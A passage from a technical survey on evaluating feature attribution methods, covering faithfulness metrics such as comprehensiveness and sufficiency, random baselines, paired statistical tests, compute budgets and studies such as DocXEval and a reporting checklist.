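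Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which gave the best results and required little computation. But in about a quarter of pairs, these metrics did not score the real explanation above the random one, even though the difference should be easy to detect. Some of these failures may come from the explanations rather than the metrics, since two of the six attribution methods discard signs. Averaging over many texts compares methods much more reliably than any single score does. Even so, a metric that distinguishes LIME from random numbers doesn't necessarily show whether LIME or SHAP is better.

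Diagnosticity also depends on the test conditions, so comprehensiveness won't always score 77%. Zhao and Aletras used a different mix of datasets and attribution methods, and obtained figures below 40% for normalised versions of the same two metrics. They also found that the metrics ranked the attribution methods differently.

A better test would use pairs in which the more faithful explanation is known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) takes a step toward this for explanations written in ordinary language, by editing what a language model has learned and comparing explanations that fit the edit with ones that don't. Metrics for such explanations also conflict. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two metrics that classify explanations as faithful or unfaithful gave different results for 48% of the questions in one dataset, on average over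 four models, which is close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

### Searching for the best score

If comprehensiveness and sufficiency are good measures of faithfulness, we could search for the best-scoring ranking and use it as the explanation. Hase and colleagues had already searched for explanations this way. Zhou and Shah argue that this possibility of searching should change how researchers think about evaluation. They call a metric solvable if a search can find the explanation that maximises it.

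Comprehensiveness is solvable in this sense because it depends only on the input and the model, and the explanation method has access to both. Accuracy isn't, because a classifier doesn't have access to the correct labels of the test data.

Zhou and Shah used beam search to rank the words in film-review sentences by maximising comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, then checked whether the rankings also did well on other measures. One was the share of words they had to remove before the prediction changed. For another, they assigned random labels to the texts, planted a sentence such as "This is a great movie!" according to the new label, and trained a model that could succeed only by using the planted sentences. They planted sentences in either one class or both and measured precision, the share of planted words that an explanation ranked at the top.

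| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Words removed before change | Precision, one class planted | Precision, both classes planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.2% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28.1% | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 36.1% | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 40.6% | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Gradient size | 0.327 | 0.108 | 54.5% | 0.77 | 0.70 |
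| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 72.3% | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The search took 4.4 seconds per sentence with a beam of 100, compared with 4.8 for LIME. With a beam of 1, it took 0.4 seconds and still beat LIME on both target metrics.

This may expose a flaw in the metrics, because a high score is no longer independent evidence of quality when a method searches for explanations that score well. This is the worry behind Goodhart's law. Unlike the wrapper that inflated ERASER scores by changing the model, this search changes only the explanation. But it could still exploit accidents, such as a word that affects the prediction only in one badly damaged version of the sentence.

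Zhou and Shah found little sign of this. When they randomly disturbed the order of the words, the search's scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods but remained the best. The search also did well on most metrics it hadn't optimized. One exception was a metric on which random explanations beat every real method. Zhou and Shah attribute that result to a flaw in the metric.

They prefer to treat a metric as a definition of what people want. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency define a good explanation, there is no reason to use LIME when a search scores better on them in less time. This is convincing for someone who wants to know which words the model's score depends on under a particular removal operator, because the search finds those words directly.

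It is less convincing for someone who wants to know what the model learned to use. When both classes contained planted sentences, the search had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency by design, yet it found the planted words less often than LIME, occlusion or even plain gradients. Zhou and Shah explain that removing a planted sentence in this case doesn't turn the text into an example of the other class, so the model's score is a poor guide to the sentence's importance. The search also produces a ranking but no scores.

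Beating LIME on comprehensiveness is only a small achievement for a new attribution method, since a simple search does so too. Zhou and Shah would rather judge explanations by whether they help people with a practical task, such as finding a spurious pattern in a model, although that would test usefulness rather than faithfulness.

They also observe that, conversely, any attribution method can serve as a metric. If we score explanations by their distance from the method's output, the method itself always comes first. Testing attention by its correlation with integrated gradients uses integrated gradients as the metric in this way, so the result measures attention's faithfulness only if we already accept integrated gradients as the definition of faithfulness.

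## A protocol for comparing attribution methods

Reasonable measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, so a researcher who picks the measure after seeing the results can often find one that favours a particular method. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, sorted the evaluation measures in 362 publications into 41 groups and found that the field has neither a standard protocol nor a consensus on which measures to use.

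In *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024), switching between two common ways of altering MNIST images completely changed the outcome of a faithfulness comparison. Choosing among settings can produce a misleading result even when nobody intends to mislead. Suppose two methods are equally good, and a researcher tries five settings, each equally likely to favour either method. If the settings were independent, at least one would favour the researcher's preferred method 97% of the time.

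### The steps in order

Steps 1 to 7 should be complete before anyone looks at the results.

1. State the claim, because "LIME and SHAP give similar explanations" needs an agreement measure, while "LIME is more faithful than SHAP" needs a test on the model.
2. Fix the model, the inputs and the class to explain (usually the one the model predicts for the complete input), because evidence for one class is often evidence against another.
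3. Choose between probabilities and logits, because a fall in a two-class model's logit from 8 to 4 lowers its probability only from 0.9997 to 0.982.
4. Choose the feature unit (token, word, image region or table column) and convert every method's scores to it, because rankings of different units aren't comparable.
5. Decide how to treat signs and ties, and set p and the list depth for RBO, because each of these choices can change which rankings look similar.
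6. Choose a removal operator, and preferably a second one as a check, because the model's response depends on what replaces the missing features.
7. Choose the removal depths and give every method the same number of features at each depth, because removing more features usually lowers the score more.
8. Run every method that uses random sampling with several seeds, to learn how much of the difference between methods is noise.
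9. Score random orderings and the reverse of each method's ordering, because random orderings give the chance level and a reversed ordering that scores better exposes a backwards ranking.
10. Report both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, with the curves as well as their averages, because very different curves can have the same average.
11. Report agreement beside its chance level, because that level varies with the number of features.
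12. Compare methods on the same inputs, with a paired test or a bootstrap interval, because some inputs give high scores to every method.

A claim about two models also requires normalised scores, since each model has its own attainable range.

The running example shows why step 10 includes the curves. The orders (A, E, D, B, C) and (C, A, E, D, B) both have an average comprehensiveness of 0.64. Removing the top feature lowers the output by 0.40 for the first order and 0.20 for the second, but removing the top two lowers it by 0.45 for the first and 0.60 for the second. The first order is therefore better for someone who wants a single main reason, and the second is better for someone who wants two.

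### Random baselines

One random ordering per input is enough for an average over many inputs, but judging a single explanation requires more than one. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares each rationale with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. In its example, a model assigns "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and an empty text 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, a normalised sufficiency of 0.79. If 46 of the 50 random pairs score lower, the rationale has a win rate of 92%.

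The chance level of the win rate is slightly below 50% because ties count as losses. A five-word text has ten possible pairs of words, so a random pair matches a two-word rationale, and therefore ties with it, one time in ten. This lowers the chance level to about 45%.

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradients on seven language models and four English datasets. When they deleted the other words, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of 56 comparisons, mostly for gradients. Six of these were above 47%, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 500 texts. Others were clearly worse than random, such as the 29.5% for gradients with GPT-2 on e-SNLI.

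Their results also support using a second removal operator. For attention in Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, the win rate was 86.4% when words were deleted but 42.6% when words from other texts replaced the removed ones. For attention in Qwen on the same dataset, the win rates were 77.3% and 77.5%, which is much stronger evidence that its attention weights pick out useful words.

High raw scores can be especially misleading when any removal damages the output. Basu and Chakraborty ran 120 tests in which the features were steps of a model's written reasoning. Thresholds of 0.5 on raw comprehensiveness and 55% on the win rate gave different verdicts in 53 tests, and raw comprehensiveness gave the favourable verdict in 49 of those. In one case, raw comprehensiveness was 0.96 but the win rate was 36%.

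### Paired tests and intervals

To calculate a bootstrap interval for the difference between two methods on 1,000 texts, we draw 1,000 texts at random from the set, allowing repeats, and compute the average difference. We repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

Each draw must use the same texts for both methods. Suppose each method's comprehensiveness has a standard deviation of 0.30 across texts, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9. The 95% interval for the difference is then about ±0.008 if we pair the scores by text, but ±0.026 if we ignore the pairing. The interval around a difference of 0.02 would therefore exclude zero only if we pair the scores.

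*Playing the network backward* (2026) is a good model for this kind of reporting. It resamples the test images 10,000 times, uses the same images for every method, and tests each method against the best one. It applies Holm's correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter when there are more comparisons. Because the best method is chosen from the same results used in the tests, correcting for every pair of methods would be safer.

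*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) tests each method against random scores for the same images. It uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which doesn't assume that the differences follow a normal distribution, and reports the median difference whenever the test is significant. Studies should always give the size of the difference, because even a trivial difference becomes significant with enough inputs.

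The units in a test also have to be independent. A scanned form can contain nearly 200 words whose labels each need an explanation, but 50 forms are only 50 independent examples. Treating each word as a separate example would make the confidence interval much too narrow. Scores from several seeds on one text aren't independent either, so we should average them before resampling.

### How many model runs a comparison needs

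Suppose we compare five methods on 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each. ERASER's bins contain 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 tokens, so each ranking needs five model runs for comprehensiveness and five for sufficiency. Testing every cutoff from 1 to 99 tokens instead needs 99 runs for each measure. All methods share the runs on the complete and the empty text.

| Purpose | Binned AOPC | Full-sweep AOPC |
|---|---|---|
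| Complete and empty texts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Five methods, both measures | 50,000 | 990,000 |
| Ten random orderings | 100,000 | 990,000 |
| Five reversed orderings | 40,000 | 0 |
| Total | 192,000 | 1,982,000 |

Reversed orderings need no extra runs in a full sweep, because reversing a ranking only swaps its comprehensiveness and sufficiency. With bins, only the 50% bin produces the same inputs for a ranking and its reverse. Random orderings also take relatively little compute in a full sweep, since 99 runs give the chance level for both measures.

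If each run takes a tenth of a second, the binned comparison takes about 5 hours and the full sweep about 55. Removing five tokens at a time would cut the sweep's running time to about a fifth and still show the shape of the curve. An extra seed for one method adds 10,000 runs to the binned comparison or 198,000 to the full sweep, and a second removal operator nearly doubles the total.

Producing the explanations can take more computation than evaluating them. LIME with 200 samples per text needs 200,000 runs, more than the entire binned comparison.

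### DocXEval

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, October 2026), one of the most thorough recent comparisons, tested 13 attribution methods on models that read documents such as letters, forms and receipts. Seven methods use gradients or a similar backward pass, four alter the input, and two use attention. BERT and RoBERTa read only the text, LiLT also uses the page layout, and LayoutLMv3 uses the text, layout and page image. The eight datasets covered three tasks: classifying documents, labelling words (as part of a date or an address, for example) and answering questions. The study used 17 measures to evaluate explanations for 50 to 1,000 documents per dataset.

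They converted all scores to scores for whole words and image patches. They divided each word's total score by its number of tokens so that long words wouldn't rank high just because they contain more tokens. This can put words in the wrong order for methods whose scores can be summed. If integrated gradients gives each of a word's three tokens 0.2, the word's total attribution is 0.6, but after the division it ranks below a one-token word with 0.3.

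To choose the removal operator, they adapted Hase and colleagues' test. They replaced 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the features at random and kept the operator that reduced the model's performance least. For LayoutLMv3, they kept the mask token for text and an average image for patches. The attribution methods and the measures used the same replacements.

They calculated AOPC with features removed in descending, ascending and random order, averaging the random-order result over three permutations. The main score was the descending AOPC minus the random one. They also reported sufficiency and the area between the descending and ascending curves. The text gives the step size as 1% of the features, but the table of settings lists 200 bins for AOPC, which would make each step 0.5%.

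Occlusion, attention, feature ablation (which replaces one feature at a time) and integrated gradients had the best average ranks for faithfulness. Plain gradients, guided back-propagation, gradients times input and DeepLIFT ranked lowest on most measures. Saifullah and colleagues consider occlusion the most reliable method, though it has the usual advantage of working like the faithfulness tests, which also remove parts of the input.

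KernelSHAP did poorly, but it had only 200 samples for inputs that could have thousands of features. The researchers acknowledge that its rank therefore reflects a rough approximation to Shapley values.

Several faithfulness measures, including AOPC, sufficiency and the area between the curves, correlated strongly with each other. This is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent measures would be, because the area between the curves is defined as comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. Two other measures were uninformative. Infidelity was nearly identical for most methods, and a yes-or-no version of monotonicity was almost always "no" because a single small dip in a long curve fails the test.

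To test significance, the protocol treats each combination of dataset and model as one observation and compares every pair of methods using Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction. This tests whether a method tends to win across settings, not just on one model, but it has little power within a single task. Thirteen methods make 78 pairs, and classification has only 12 combinations, so no difference there can be significant unless at least one method beats another in all 12. Question answering has just four combinations, too few for any pairwise difference to be significant.

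DocXEval covers most of the twelve steps, including a shared feature unit, equal removal depths, random and reversed orderings, and full curves. It omits repeated seeds for LIME and KernelSHAP, a second removal operator for the main results, and intervals over documents. It also has no agreement measure such as RBO, although its best methods disagreed. On one collection of scanned documents, attention attributed LayoutLMv3's predictions mainly to the page image, while integrated gradients attributed them mainly to the text.

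### Equal numbers of tokens

Equal budgets are easy to set when every method scores the same units. *CASE* (2025), for example, removes the top 5% of image regions for each method and compares the drops in confidence with a paired t-test. Equal budgets are harder to set for the three types of explanation that Sun compared: single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of spans (a phrase from each of two texts). The top-ranked item contains one token in the first type, two in the second and usually more in the third.

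Sun's solution is a "dynamic threshold", the number of different tokens in the top k span pairs for a given text. If the top two span pairs contain seven different tokens, the single-token explanation also gets its top seven tokens, and the token-pair explanation gets enough pairs to cover seven. Token pairs can't always match the threshold exactly, because three pairs without shared tokens cover six tokens and four cover eight.

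In the thesis, Sun compared the three types on BERT and BART, using two datasets and three ways of calculating the scores, for 12 cases in total. Sun counted how often the model's predicted class changed and defined sufficiency as the share of predictions that stayed the same, so higher is better, whereas in ERASER lower is better. Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven of the 12 cases, and span pairs had the best sufficiency in seven.

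The threshold equalises the largest number of tokens but not the average. According to the thesis's appendix, the test adds one item at a time and averages over the steps. In the example above, single tokens would be scored at every total from 1 to 7 tokens, an average of 4. If the first span pair contained four tokens, span pairs would be scored at totals of 4 and 7, an average of 5.5. Span pairs therefore keep more of the text on average, which may explain part of their advantage on sufficiency. Single tokens did well on comprehensiveness even though they remove less of the text on average.

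Sun's comparison covers the feature budget, both faithfulness measures and a random baseline, although the baseline matches the average number of tokens over the dataset rather than the number for each text. It removes tokens only by replacing them with the mask token. Its main results count how often each type came first, without testing whether the differences exceed noise.

### A reporting checklist

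The ten-item checklist that Sarpong and Commey proposed in July 2026 covers what a study should disclose about its attributions:

1. the model and the exact output to explain;
2. the feature unit, and any change to the scores such as taking absolute values;
3. the baseline;
4. what it means for a feature to be absent;
5. the path or sampling design;
6. which mathematical properties the method satisfies;
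7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the approximation error;
8. whether the explanation changes when the model's weights or training labels are randomised;
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
10. known weaknesses of the method in that setting.

One worked example uses integrated gradients to explain an image classifier. It specifies a blurred image as the baseline and 200 steps along the path, which gives an error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps. This is enough detail to reproduce the attributions.

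The evidence in the examples is harder to interpret because the checklist doesn't require a chance level. One example gives an infidelity of 0.012 for SHAP on a credit-risk model. If the noise in the test typically changed the predicted probability by 0.1, an explanation that gave every feature a score of 0 would have an infidelity of 0.01, which is slightly better.

The checklist covers steps 2 to 4 and part of steps 5, 6 and 8. It leaves out ties, RBO settings, equal feature budgets, random and reversed orderings, and tests of the difference between methods. It also allows a single faithfulness measure, even though comprehensiveness and sufficiency may conflict.

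Sarpong and Commey give a separate procedure for disagreements between methods. A researcher first checks that both methods explain the same output and use the same feature unit, then compares their baselines and definitions of absence, and then measures each method's approximation error against a run with more samples. The researcher should report that the methods genuinely disagree only if these checks reveal no difference.

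### Matching the measure to the question

Comparing a ranking with a human rationale requires a different measure, because a rationale has no order. One option is average precision, which Sun uses and which doesn't require choosing k. For each word that people marked, we take the share of marked words among those ranked at or above it, then average these shares. Suppose people marked A and C in the running example. Method P ranks them first and third, so its average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. Q also scores 0.83 and R scores 0.75, while random rankings average 0.59.

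On e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between faithfulness, measured by win rate, and plausibility, measured by overlap with human-marked words. The correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value for each of three models. With about 400 texts per model, they could have missed a weak correlation but probably not one of 0.14 or more.

| Question | Suitable measures | Compare with |
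|---|---|---|
| Does a method give the same result when rerun? | RBO between seeds, and how often the first feature changes | Identical rankings and the chance level |
| Do two methods agree about one model? | RBO, top-k intersection and sign agreement | The chance level and each method's agreement with its own reruns |
| Which of two methods is more faithful to one model? | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, with paired intervals | Random orderings of the same inputs |
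| Does one method find that two models use the same features? | RBO between the models' rankings | The chance level and retrained copies of one model |
| Is one method more faithful to one model than to another? | Normalised comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Random orderings on each model |
| Does an explanation match a human rationale? | Average precision, or top-k intersection with k equal to the number of marked words | Random rankings |
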